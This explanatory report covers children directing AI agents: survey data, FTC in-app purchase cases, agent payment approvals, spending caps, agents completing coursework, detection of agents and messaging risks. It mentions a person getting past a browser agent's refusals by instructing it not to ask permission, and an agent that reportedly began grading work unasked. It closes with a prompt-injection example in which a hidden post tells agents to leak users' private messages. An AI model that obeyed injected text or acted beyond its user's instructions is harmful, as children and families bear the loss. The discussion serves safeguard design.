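# Children and Teenagers Directing AI Agents, and the Safeguards That Fit Them

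## What it means for a child to direct AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, an email account or a payment card, whereas a chatbot only replies in text. Anyone who can type a request can direct an agent, and some who do are minors (people under 18). Researchers have studied young people's use of chatbots far more than their use of agents, so most claims about children and agents rest partly on evidence about chatbots.

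A chatbot answers a message and stops, while an agent works in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result (a web page, an error message, a reply from a stranger) goes back to the model, which picks the next action without a new instruction from the user. This cycle, called the agentic loop, runs until the job is done, it reaches a limit on time or money, or somebody stops it. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) describes how Auto-GPT, an early agent program, has the model write out thoughts, reasoning, a plan and criticism at each step. The paper places agents on a continuum from close human supervision to considerable independence, and argues that the need for a human override grows with their independence. One common form of supervision is the approval prompt, which asks a person to confirm an action before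 the agent takes it.

An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. A multi-agent system is several agents working on one job, usually with one dividing the work among the others. This can save time, but it can also cause failures because each agent may see only its own part. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) give the example of a home where a child and a neurodivergent relative want opposite lighting and the agents' actions conflict. They propose a single agent that weighs everyone's needs. In their own early tests, it broke safety rules less often than multi-agent versions did, but the size of the difference is unclear. They report rates of 0% for the single agent and 7% for multi-agent versions in one place, but 1.5% and 4.2% in another. The conflict they describe is easy to imagine, but these results are thin evidence for preferring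 one design over the other.

One instruction to an AI agent can set off dozens of actions, many of them involving other people, and some happen while the child is asleep or at school. Directing an agent may still feel to a child much like chatting, because the text box looks the same. A child who gets bad advice from a chatbot has a chance to reconsider before acting on it. An agent acts without giving the child that chance, unless its designers add an approval prompt.

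### A pair of trainers

Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells an agent to find a certain pair of second-hand trainers in her size, negotiate the price below $60 and buy them. The agent works in a browser where her mother once saved a credit card.

The agent opens several resale sites, reads a few dozen listings and picks three. All three sellers use a marketplace that accepts messages only from members, so the agent fills in the sign-up form with the girl's name, email address and date of birth, and ticks the box to accept the terms. If the site admits only adults, the form should block the sign-up, unless the girl has supplied a false birth year or the agent enters one. At 10:20 the agent sends each seller an offer of $45, and the girl goes to bed. One seller answers at 6:50 the next morning, the agent raises its offer, and by the time she is in her first lesson the price is $55. The agent pays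 with the saved card and gives the seller her home address.

| Act | Whom it affects | What anyone can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The girl, slightly: the sites log the visits | Nothing needs undoing |
| Account sign-up | The girl, whose details the marketplace now holds; the marketplace, which may have a minor on its books under a false age | She can close the account, though the marketplace may keep some data |
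| Messages to sellers | Three strangers, who may set the shoes aside or turn other buyers away | A second message can withdraw an offer, but the seller has read the first |
| Payment | The mother, whose money it is, and the seller, who may already have posted the shoes | Possibly all of it, through the seller, the marketplace or the card company |
| Giving the address | The whole household | Nothing |

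The girl typed one sentence and was awake for perhaps half of what followed. Payment is the obvious step to guard, but it also has the best-established remedy, a refund, which has no equivalent for a message or home address that has already been sent.

Subagents would make the job faster but the outcome harder to predict. If the main agent started one subagent for each seller and told each to buy at any price under $60, two could close a deal before either reported back. The mother would then have paid for two pairs, even though every agent had followed its instructions.

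### How many minors use AI, and how many use agents

The most detailed recent figures come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these children, 86% said they used AI in some form, 24% used it daily, and 67% had used a chatbot. Among the AI users, 78% used it on their own device, 44% on a school device, and 26% on a shared family device.

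On 27 October, the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, published newer figures from a separate survey of 1,211 young people of the same ages. Its *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion (a chatbot that plays a friend or partner). The most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. In March, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds reported having used a chatbot, but the October publication puts the figure for the same ages at "nearly half". Such figures are probably accurate to within about ten percentage points.

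Parents know only part of this. When Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents in the autumn of 2025, 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. French parents also underestimate their children's use, according to Euronews' *French kids use AI far more than their parents think, survey finds* (2026). The true gap could be wider, because Pew recruited its teenagers through their parents, which gives a child who hides her use at home some reason to play it down. The polling firm behind the March survey also recruited through parents, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026).

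Parents also differ in how well they know the tools. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) drew on surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 young people aged 12 to 18, and found that higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers more to use it. Common Sense Media found little difference by income in whether children use AI at all. If both are right, some children lack a parent who could understand an agent's settings page, even though they use AI as much as children who have one.

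None of these figures measures how many minors have given an agent a task. The definition of AI that Common Sense Media showed its respondents listed chatbots, search summaries, image and video generators, learning tools and writing assistants. A teenager who had an agent shop for her would appear in the results, if at all, as a chatbot user. The figure closest to a measure of agent use is the 75% of young AI users who had created "images, videos, stories, music, or apps" with AI, but building an app is only one item on that list. The chatbot figures do show how many minors already use the kind of product in which companies now offer agents.

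### What is different about a minor

An adult's agent can also buy the wrong shoes, but when a minor gives the instruction, a parent often pays, and the device is often the parent's too. Among AI users aged 9 to 12, 37% use AI on a shared family device, where saved passwords and cards may be a click away. Minors also have limited legal capacity and can often back out of a contract that would bind an adult, so the seller takes on a risk he cannot see.

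Children and teenagers are still developing judgment. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies on young people and AI, cites one in which children took longer answers as a sign of a smarter system. In the March survey, only 35% of children knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Both findings concern conversational AI. If they also apply to agents, a child may believe an agent's report that the job went well, or tap "yes" on an approval prompt because the text above it sounds competent.

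Teenagers also have time to keep trying. Of those in the October publication, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. A bored 15-year-old loses very little when an AI refuses her request, and she can spend all afternoon rewording it. Saha and colleagues found several studies in which young people got round automated moderation or rephrased their prompts to bypass a chatbot's protections. They conclude that "the protected population is also an adversary," which is unusual in security design.

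However, minors also have a claim to some privacy and to growing independence. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives under-18s a right to privacy and expects parents' guidance to follow the child's developing capacities, which means less of it at 16 than at 9. Ignoring these claims also causes practical problems. In the studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, constant monitoring made teenagers feel watched and damaged trust between them and their parents, and automatic alerts could reach a parent when telling that parent was unsafe. Children still said that immediate danger should not stay between them and a chatbot. Agents make the conflict between privacy and oversight worse, because a full log of an agent's work can include the emails it opened and the pages it visited as well as the conversation.

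### Four points where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can control who gets in, limit what the agent may reach, require approval for some actions, or help someone notice afterwards what the agent did. The trainers show how these differ.

Controlling who can use an agent means setting an age limit and enforcing it. The service can ask users for a birth date, estimate their age from account behavior, or check a document or a face. An effective limit would have stopped the Tuesday job before the first search, but it would also have stopped the girl from using the agent to plan her revision. It does nothing if she uses her mother's account.

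Limits on reach restrict which tools, sites and accounts an agent can use and how much money it can spend. Security engineers call this idea least privilege, which means giving each party only the access it needs. Saha and colleagues apply it to the information that passes between a child's chatbot and a parent, and it fits agents at least as well. Without the saved card, the agent could still have searched and bargained, but at worst it would have annoyed a seller. Many parental controls are limits of this kind.

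What an approval prompt prevents depends on who answers it. A prompt on the girl's own phone guards against the agent's mistakes, such as the second pair, but does little to stop a purchase that she wants and her mother would forbid. A prompt to her mother guards against both, provided her mother reads it. People can quickly have too much to check. In one project in the review, they had to check all 180 books that an AI had generated. A parent who is asked to approve each message to each seller will soon say yes automatically.

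Someone may find out afterwards what an agent did from a card statement, a log of its actions or an alert from the company. Finding out helps most when the act can still be reversed, so it suits the payment far better than the messages. It also requires someone who can respond, and it cannot rely on the child to speak up. In the March survey, 17% of young chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Of these, 33% told a trusted adult and 53% did not. That question was about content, but a child whose agent has spent her mother's money may be no more willing to mention it.

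### What the research covers

Saha and colleagues' paper, published in October 2026, is the broadest review of this research so far that also records whether anyone has tested the safeguards. They searched eight conferences and journals in human-computer interaction, responsible AI, and security and privacy for papers that combined words for young people, for AI, and for safety, risk or harm. They found 735 records after removing duplicates and kept 100 empirical studies from 2019 to 2026, 71 of them from one conference, CHI. One author did most of the screening and coding. For each study they recorded the risks it reported, the countermeasures it offered, and whether each countermeasure had been only proposed, built as a working system, or also evaluated.

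The risks fall into nine groups. Six come from an existing taxonomy of risks to young people from generative AI: behavioral and social development, mental wellbeing, toxic content, misuse and exploitation, bias, and privacy. The reviewers added three: loss of control and agency, poor usability and exclusion, and unreliable systems. The cases include pupils who copied generated text, a teenager who could not stay off a companion site for more than an hour, and fake nude images of classmates.

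Few safeguards have been evaluated. Of the review's 80 links between a risk and a countermeasure, 14 (18%) rested on something researchers had evaluated and 40 on proposals alone. Five of the 36 types of risk had no countermeasure (elsewhere the paper lists 34 types). The evaluations often measured technical performance, such as a classifier's accuracy, rather than whether children were safer. No study tested a safeguard after users had had a chance to adapt to it, which is a serious gap because teenagers have plenty of time to keep trying to get around one. The review leaves out most clinical, legal and industry work, so better tests may exist elsewhere, and its counts don't measure how often each harm occurs.

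Very few of the 100 studies reviewed by Saha and colleagues seem to concern agents that act, though the review doesn't give a count. Its search terms include "chatbot", "AI companion" and "ChatGPT" but not "agent", although the plain term "AI" would have caught many such papers. The systems described are mostly chatbots, companions, tutors, voice assistants, smart-home devices and software that classifies or scores children. The two studies closest to the topic are one of children who programmed by describing what they wanted and letting AI write the code, and one of how families imagine household agents that protect them from threats. None of the 100 studies contains empirical evidence of financial exploitation, which is on the taxonomy's list of risks to young people.

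## Children's unauthorized purchases, from app stores to agent wallets

Between 2014 and 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought four cases against Apple, Amazon, Google and Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, over payment systems that let children spend their parents' money. None involved an AI agent, and a child pressed a button for every purchase. But an agent's purchases also depend on a family's consent to be charged, and these cases are still the best record of how that consent goes wrong because they include internal emails, complaint counts and refund totals.

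### One password, many purchases

Many children's games in Apple's App Store sold virtual items for between 99 cents and $99.99 each. Apple asked for the account holder's password when a child tried to buy one, but the FTC alleged that the child could then buy without limit for 15 minutes without entering the password again. Apple did not tell parents about this window, and its password screen often did not explain that entering the password would complete a purchase. One consumer reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game Tap Pet Hotel, and Apple received at least tens of thousands of complaints about such charges. In January 2014, Apple agreed to pay at least $32.5 million in full refunds, to get "express, informed consent" before billing for in-app items, and to let customers who consent to future charges withdraw that consent at any time.

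eWeek's *Apple to Pay $32.5M for Kids' In-App Shopping Sprees* reported that two of the commissioners objected to Apple's failure to disclose the window, even after all the complaints, but not to the window itself. A third, Joshua Wright, dissented, arguing that a very small share of customers were harmed while the rest benefited from the convenience. On the majority's view, a company may let one approval cover many purchases if it makes this clear to the person approving. That could allow agents to have standing permission to spend.

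Google began with less protection than Apple. When it introduced in-app charges in 2011, it required no password, so a child could buy something by tapping a pop-up box. Google added a password prompt in the second half of 2012, but the FTC (2014) found that the prompt gave no information about the charge and that Google didn't disclose that entering the password allowed further purchases without it for 30 minutes. Google's employees called the resulting refund requests "friendly fraud" and "family fraud". In September 2014 the company settled, agreeing to refund at least $19 million, follow the same consent rule as Apple, and contact everyone who had made an in-app purchase to explain how to claim a refund.

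Amazon also started without a password requirement, in November 2011, and within weeks its own staff were calling the situation a "near house on fire". From March 2012 it required a password for any single charge above $20. The FTC (2014) pointed out in its complaint that a child could still make any number of purchases below that amount. One Amazon employee had remarked that customers would be less upset over a $20 product than a $99 one. In early 2013 Amazon began asking for a password in some other cases, but entering it once often allowed further purchases without a password for 15 minutes to an hour. It put proper consent in place on its newer devices only in June 2014, shortly before the commission voted to sue.

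Amazon fought the case and lost in April 2016, when a federal judge ruled that billing account holders without their express, informed consent was an unfair practice under the FTC Act. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, the judge refused to issue a permanent injunction because he saw no real danger that Amazon would do it again. More than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds. The ruling matters more to other companies than the settlements do, since a settlement binds only the company that signs it.

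The FTC traces the principle of informed consent back to the early days of mail order, and the principle applies to any technology. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. Parents could not reasonably avoid charges made during a window they had never heard of. A company whose agent shows the price and asks for a fingerprint for every purchase has a much better defense, even if the fingerprint is a child's.

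### Fortnite's saved cards

In December 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million to settle FTC charges over its billing and $275 million to settle separate charges over children's privacy. Fortnite is free to play, but players buy costumes and other items with V-Bucks, a virtual currency. According to the FTC, Epic saved the card attached to an account by default, so a child could buy V-Bucks by pressing one button, without further consent from the cardholder. One parent authorized a single purchase for an 11-year-old, who then spent $140 in less than eight days.

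Other charges were accidental. On phones, the button to preview an item was very close to the button to buy it. On PlayStation, the preview and purchase buttons were swapped for certain items. Epic received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. Its fraud consultant had recommended asking for the card's security code before charging a saved card, and other staff had proposed a confirmation screen. Epic rejected the screen partly because it might reduce "impulse purchases".

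Refunds were also hard to get. The designer of the refund page reported that no player had found it in the latest round of testing, and a superior told him to leave it where it was. When customers disputed charges through their card company, Epic locked their accounts, so a family that contested one payment could lose everything it had legitimately bought. The FTC's final order bans such lockouts and requires Epic to get affirmative consent for charges.

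In December 2024, two years after the settlement, the FTC (2025) sent the first 629,344 refunds, worth more than $72 million, or about $114 each. A second round in June 2025 included 969,173 payments worth more than $126 million, or about $130 each. These amounts suggest that a typical family lost a moderate sum, perhaps through several small purchases, and that the $2,600 hotel bill was an extreme case.

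### Who receives the prompt when an agent buys

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, gained the ability to make payments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a digital wallet that lets an agent pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The agent assembles the order. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) explains that the user then reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The wallet pays with a token that substitutes for the card number, so a dishonest shop or a hijacked agent gets no card number to reuse, but the token does not verify who is holding the phone.

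Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) says the wallet is for users aged 18 and over. At first it required a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to its $20 plan, and American subscribers to that plan can now use the wallet too (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Far more parents have a $20 subscription than a $100 one, so far more children now live with an account that can buy things.

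Muse, Meta's free personal agent, is also for adults only. It can keep comparing products after the user closes the app, but Meta says the user must approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). Albu (2026) reports in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Muse can pay at shops on Shopify's platform, but that Amazon blocks it from its site. A shop that bans agents also protects families, but only from agent purchases at that shop.

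Both designs avoid the faults in the FTC cases. Neither has a period when purchases go through without a prompt, and neither allows purchases with a saved card alone. But in both, the prompt goes to whoever is using the account. If a 12-year-old picks up her father's unlocked phone and asks his agent for a game controller, the request for approval appears on the phone she is holding. This is probably common, since many younger children use AI on a shared family device.

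The fingerprint or face check is then the only barrier left, and its strength depends on how the family set up the device. An iPhone or iPad with a fingerprint reader can store up to five fingerprints, and Face ID accepts a second face. A parent who added a child's fingerprint so the child could unlock the tablet and watch films has also enabled the child to pass fingerprint checks in many apps. Many apps also accept the device's passcode when the scan fails, and plenty of children know the passcode. The check is still much safer than a saved card and a single button, and it would stop most young children who borrow a phone, provided they aren't enrolled on it.

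Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 payment and technology firms, is a more general set of technical rules that any agent, shop or card company can adopt. It relies on mandates, which are digital records of what the user authorized, signed with a cryptographic key so that any later change can be detected. If the user is present, the shop presents the final basket and she signs a mandate for those items at that price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs a mandate in advance with conditions such as a product, a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent may complete a purchase that meets them. The card network and the bank also receive a record that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

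Under this protocol, the girl whose agent bought second-hand trainers overnight would sign an advance mandate for one pair in her size below $60, and the seller and the bank could both check that the $55 order fell within it. If two subagents each bought a pair, the record would show that she had authorized only one. That would make an agent's mistake much easier to prove than it is from a chat log. However, a bank may well treat a valid signature as evidence that the girl's mother approved the purchase, when it proves only that somebody used the key on her mother's device.

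Advance mandates also let an agent buy without the user reviewing the basket first. Steele reports that OpenAI, too, expects users to be able to delegate purchases to their agents over time. Such delegation resembles Apple's 15-minute window, except that the user knows about it and it may last for weeks. If a child sets or changes the conditions, the parent may learn of it from the card statement.

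No product described so far sends the prompt to a second person. Apple introduced a feature that does, Ask to Buy, in 2014, months after its settlement. When a child asks to buy an app, the request goes to a parent's own device, and the purchase waits until the parent answers. This works because the child has a separate account identified as a child's. Adult-only agents have no such accounts, so a child who uses one is either using an adult's account or has lied about her age. In both cases, the software has no linked parent account to send the request to.

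In its release notes of 29 September 2025, OpenAI announced both parental controls and Instant Checkout, a feature that let American users buy from Etsy sellers inside a chat. Devicebase's *Parental Controls* (2025), a repost of those notes, lists settings for quiet hours, voice, memory, image generation and the use of conversations in training, but none for purchases. Users could pay in one tap with a card on file. Instant Checkout was a shopping button in a chatbot rather than an agent acting alone, and OpenAI soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr.

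### Cancelling the contract and disputing the charge

A parent who finds an unwanted purchase has two legal routes to a refund, one through the contract with the seller and the other through the card.

In most US states a person under 18 can cancel, or "disaffirm", a contract before her 18th birthday or within a reasonable time after it, while the adult on the other side remains bound. She normally has to return whatever she still has of what she bought, and some states let the seller deduct something from the refund for wear. The main exception covers necessaries such as food, medical care and basic clothing, for which she must pay a reasonable price. Collectible trainers for a girl who already owns shoes are unlikely to count as necessaries.

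The right to cancel belongs to the minor, so it matters who made the contract. If the girl's agent signed up to the marketplace in her own name, she made the contract and can cancel it. If the agent used her mother's account, the seller's records show an adult customer. The seller will argue that the mother is the buyer, and the mother will answer that she never agreed to anything. In 2012 a federal court in California let a similar claim against Facebook go ahead. A boy had permission to spend $20 in a game on his mother's card. Facebook kept the card details, and he spent several hundred dollars more, apparently believing he was using play money.

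A cardholder's liability for a purchase depends on whether the person who used the card had authority to do so. For credit cards, federal law caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. Use counts as unauthorized only if the person had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The debit card rule is stricter. A cardholder who gives her card to someone else (the guidance on the rule mentions family members) is liable for everything that person spends, including sums beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized.

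Courts have sometimes been as strict about credit cards. In a 1978 Alabama case, a man lent his American Express card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and the court held the cardholder liable because he had handed over the card voluntarily. A spoken limit, then, may not bind the card company. A mother who enters her card so that her son can buy one game may therefore have less protection than a mother whose son copied the number from her purse.

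Companies know that family members are behind many of these disputes. OpenAI's *Unrecognized ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges* says that an unfamiliar charge for the company's own subscriptions or credits may come from a family member with access to the card rather than from fraud. For purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI says that existing card protections still apply to "eligible disputes". Whether a child's purchase is eligible depends on whether the child had authority to make it.

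An agent complicates both routes. American law already accepts that software can make a binding contract without human review, as long as the software's act is attributable to the person it binds. Courts have not settled who that person is when a child gives the instruction, the account belongs to the mother, and the agent picks the seller and the price. A court could treat the agent as the child's tool, which would preserve the child's right to cancel. It could also decide that a parent who left a purchasing agent open on a family tablet had given the household apparent authority to use it.

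The law also leaves a gap when the agent makes the mistake. Many states have a statute that lets a person undo an order she entered by mistake on a seller's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to correct it. Its drafters had in mind someone who types 11 when she means 1. If the buyer's own agent orders an extra item by mistake, the seller's system has worked correctly, and the seller can reasonably object to bearing the loss. It might make more sense to hold the AI company responsible, but its terms of use will probably disclaim liability.

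### Forty purchases at $20

Since refunds are slow and uncertain, it makes sense to limit the possible loss in advance. The details of the limit matter more for an agent than for a child playing a game, because boredom won't stop an agent from repeating a purchase. For example, an agent might misread a shop's confirmation page as an error and order the same $20 item up to 40 times.

| Rule | What happens | Amount spent |
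|---|---|---|
| $20 per purchase, with no daily cap | All 40 orders pass, because each one is within the limit | $800 |
| One approval, then a 15-minute window | All 40 pass if the agent places an order every 20 seconds | $800 |
| $25 a day | The first order passes; the second would bring the total to $40 | $20 that day |
| $100 a month | Five orders pass | $100 |
| Prepaid card holding $50 | Two orders pass and $10 is left | $40 |
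| A parent approves each purchase | The parent receives up to 40 prompts | Whatever the parent approves |

Much like Amazon's rule in 2012, the first rule limits the size of each purchase but not the number of purchases. A limit protects a family from an agent stuck in a buying loop only if it applies to the total spent. The period also matters. With a cap of $25 a day, an agent that starts again every morning can spend $750 in a 30-day month. A daily cap gives someone time to notice the spending, while a monthly cap directly limits how much the family can lose that month.

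Subagents acting at the same time can exceed a cumulative spending cap if it is badly built. Suppose five subagents each check how much the family has spent today, all read $0, and all place a $20 order in the same second. Each order is under the $25 daily cap, but together they total $100. To prevent this, one shared system has to reserve the money for each order before it goes out, so that the second subagent's check counts the first $20. The card issuer is well placed to do this because every payment on the card passes through it, whereas a cap in one agent's settings does not count what other agents spend.

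Agents can also cost money without buying anything from a shop, because the computing they use is a paid service. OpenAI offers an automatic reload, which charges the default payment method for more usage credits whenever the balance falls below a minimum the user sets. With a minimum of $5 and a target balance of $25, each reload costs about $20, so a child's agent that triggered 40 reloads would produce the same $800 bill, unless another limit stopped it first. Approval prompts at checkout would not help, because automatic reloads don't go through a checkout. The simplest protection is to leave automatic reload off on any account a child can reach.

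### What each control costs a family

Of these controls, only approval of each purchase on the parent's own device lets someone tell a good purchase from a bad one at the same price. It takes the parent's attention and time. The seller of the trainers accepted $55 early in the morning, and he might have sold them to someone else by the time a mother on a night shift saw the prompt. Approval also shows the parent everything a child buys, which is reasonable at 9 but intrusive at 16, when the purchase might be a book about sexuality or a present for the parent. It also works badly when an agent repeats a request, because a parent who gets ten identical prompts may assume the first nine failed and approve them all.

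A prepaid children's card limits the child and her agent to the amount a parent has loaded, unless the parent has switched on automatic top-ups. The limit applies in every shop that takes the card, and nobody has to answer prompts. Providers often charge a few dollars a month, which is a noticeable share of a $20 allowance. Some sellers refuse prepaid cards. OpenAI, for example, does not accept them for API credits, which programmers use to pay for access to its models. This would affect a teenager who builds agents more than one who shops with them. A prepaid card also does little to limit spending if a parent's credit card is still saved in the same browser.

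Cumulative caps on a parent's existing card are free where the bank offers them and need no attention until the child reaches one. A cap of $25 a day stops the runaway loop, but it also blocks the $55 trainers, so the mother has to raise it for a day and remember to lower it again. If she uses the same card herself, the cap limits her groceries too, which is a good reason to put the child's spending on a separate card. A cap also allows any purchase that fits under it, including a $15 vape from a careless seller.

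For a young child who shares the family tablet, requiring approval on the parent's own phone is worth the interruptions, because there should be few purchases to approve. For a teenager who regularly buys things through an agent, a better safeguard is a separate card with a monthly cap, with a prompt to the parent only when an order would exceed it. With a $60 cap, for example, a teenager's agent could buy one pair of trainers without waking her mother, but a second pair that took her over the cap would need her mother's approval.

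## Agents that do schoolwork and send messages in a pupil's name

A spending cap doesn't stop a child's agent from taking her history quiz or writing to her classmates, because neither costs money. The teacher grades the quiz as her work, and her classmates think she wrote the messages.

### Agents inside the learning platform

Many schools set work through a learning platform, a website where pupils read lessons, take quizzes, join class discussions and hand in assignments. One of the largest is Canvas, whose maker, Instructure, says that 40% of American school districts use it. In autumn 2025, educators began posting videos of agents doing coursework on Canvas. The Verge's *Tech companies don’t care that students use their AI agents to cheat* describes one in which ChatGPT's agent wrote and submitted an essay. Yun Moh, who designs courses at a college, gave the same agent a class icebreaker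 exercise, and it introduced itself as Moh. The English instructor Anna Mills, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, describes giving Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent, access to a free Canvas account, where it "jumped right into completing quizzes". The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* passes on a report that Comet once logged in to Canvas and began grading work without being asked.

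In February 2026 a company called Companion.AI offered Einstein, an agent built to do students' schoolwork. Futurism's *AI-bert Einstein* quotes the company's promise that it would log in to Canvas every day, watch lectures, write papers, join discussions and submit homework. Students had to give it access to their Canvas accounts, according to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns*. Einstein finished eight modules and seven quizzes of a free online statistics course in under an hour with a perfect score, according to an Atlantic article recounted in Jacobs's *Hooked on AI*. It took one quiz 15 times, so the score was partly due to the course allowing retries.

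Einstein's founder took its page down after a cease-and-desist letter from Instructure, but Watkins (2026), in *Our Course Materials Have a New Audience*, points to a newer tool called Silent Student and argues that anyone can now make a cheating tool by describing it to an AI. According to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), The New York Times reported in August 2026 that some American students were handing whole online courses to agents while they played games or scrolled on their phones.

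Adults ran the demonstrations, mostly on college courses or test accounts. The demonstrations show that agents can do schoolwork in a platform many schools use, but not how many pupils use them for it. Success also varied by product. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three browser agents that February on an online survey, which resembles a multiple-choice quiz. In the baseline conditions, Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 21 of 30 attempts, Claude's in 17 and Gemini's in none. Newer models probably do better.

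### "Let Comet ace your way through school"

Perplexity made its Comet browser free for students in September 2025, promising that they would "find answers faster than ever before", Fortune (2025) reported. It also paid people $20 for each American student they persuaded to download the browser. According to Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* (2025), one ad showed a student mixing a drink while Comet wrote "a whole assignment", and another carried a slogan about acing school. An actor in a third ad, on Instagram, told students that the browser could take quizzes for them.

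When a developer posted a 16-second clip of Perplexity's Comet completing an assignment on Coursera, an online course site, the company's chief executive replied, "Absolutely don't do this." His reply seems unlikely to reflect company policy, because Perplexity's own ads were promoting the same use. A spokesperson told The Verge that cheaters "ultimately only cheat themselves".

The agents sometimes refused academic work. Mills got past the refusals in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, by instructing it to submit assignments without asking for permission. A pupil may not know she is breaking a rule. The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting As* (2025) cites a RAND survey in which only 34% of teachers said their school or district had a policy on AI and cheating, and 80% of students said their teachers had never explained how to use AI for schoolwork.

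### Why the clicks look like the pupil's

When a pupil logs in to a website, the site gives her browser a small piece of data called a session cookie. The browser sends it back with every later request, so she doesn't have to type her password on every page. An agent in that browser uses the same cookie and the same home internet connection, so the platform receives the agent's answers from her account, laptop and internet address. An agent like Einstein runs on a remote computer, so its internet address is different, but a pupil's own address also changes when she logs in from a library or phone.

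Blackboard, another large platform maker, concludes in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) that no platform alone can reliably detect an agent, "much less block one". An Instructure spokesperson similarly told The Verge that the company "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents". Replying to a user's request on Instructure's forum, *[Account Settings] Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, its staff distinguished agents in a pupil's own browser from programs that connect through Canvas's API, an interface for software. Schools can stop pupils from creating the access tokens that programs need to use the API, but they have no equivalent setting for agents in the browser.

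An experiment published in May 2026 suggests that the platform makers gave up on detection too early. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a mock website where seven browsing agents and 56 undergraduates booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts. The site recorded properties of each browser, such as screen size and fonts, and how each visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. ChatGPT's agent and Comet pasted whole blocks of text. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, typed one key at a time, but with about 1.4 milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

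A classifier trained on this behavior told the agents apart from the students, and from each other, almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.9994, compared with 0.82 for a classifier that used only browser properties. The commercial bot detector from Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, caught only one of the seven agents.

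Schools can already try something similar. Goodman (2026), writing for the platform Moodle in *Field Notes*, describes a plugin that looks for agents in writing behavior, browser properties and other signals. Its maker and Moodle say it works, but neither gives an error rate. In the mock-site experiment, the best classifier misjudged none of roughly 109 human sessions held back for testing, but a sample of that size is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. In a school where 1,000 pupils each hand in five pieces of work a week, that would mean up to about 140 false accusations a week.

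Detection is also harder with real homework than in the experiment. A pupil who writes her essay in a word processor and pastes it into Canvas looks a little like ChatGPT's agent, and a pupil who dictates may too. Agents can also change how they enter text. Claude's agent switched from filling in fields directly to pressing keys when the researchers told it to, and a developer could easily add human-looking pauses. Detection is good enough to prompt a teacher to talk to a pupil about her essay, but a school should not punish her on that evidence alone.

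### One angry instruction, 27 messages

Far less evidence exists on messages. The risks described here are inferences from how agents work, rather than findings about real children.

Suppose a 13-year-old boy falls out with a friend and tells an agent with access to his contacts, "Let everyone in my class know what Sam did." The agent finds 27 classmates in his contacts and messages them one at a time, checking that each message has been sent before writing the next. At ten seconds a message, it finishes in four and a half minutes. If a classmate asks what happened, the agent can answer her as well, perhaps filling gaps with guesses. There may be 27 conversations in the boy's name by the time he has calmed down.

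He could have done much of this damage without an agent by posting once in the class group chat. But everyone in a group sees the same message, and somebody can object or defend Sam. The agent can write a separate message to each classmate, move to email when a chat app blocks it, and keep replying while the boy is at dinner.

### Strangers who write back

An agent that corresponds with strangers can also give away facts about a child. Suppose a girl asks her agent to sell a games console, and a buyer asks when he can collect it. The agent checks the family calendar and replies that she is home from 3:30 and her parents return at six. The answer is accurate and helps with the sale, but a stranger now knows when a child is alone. A careful adult would notice the danger, and the girl might have too if she had seen the question before the agent answered.

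The buyer in this example simply asked, but other people may try to take control of the agent with a prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow someone else's instructions. It works because a model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from the rest. The injected text can be in an email or in white letters on a white page, where the child won't see it. At school, a classmate who knows that half the class uses agents to read the discussion board could hide an instruction in his post for any agent to reply with its user's latest private messages.

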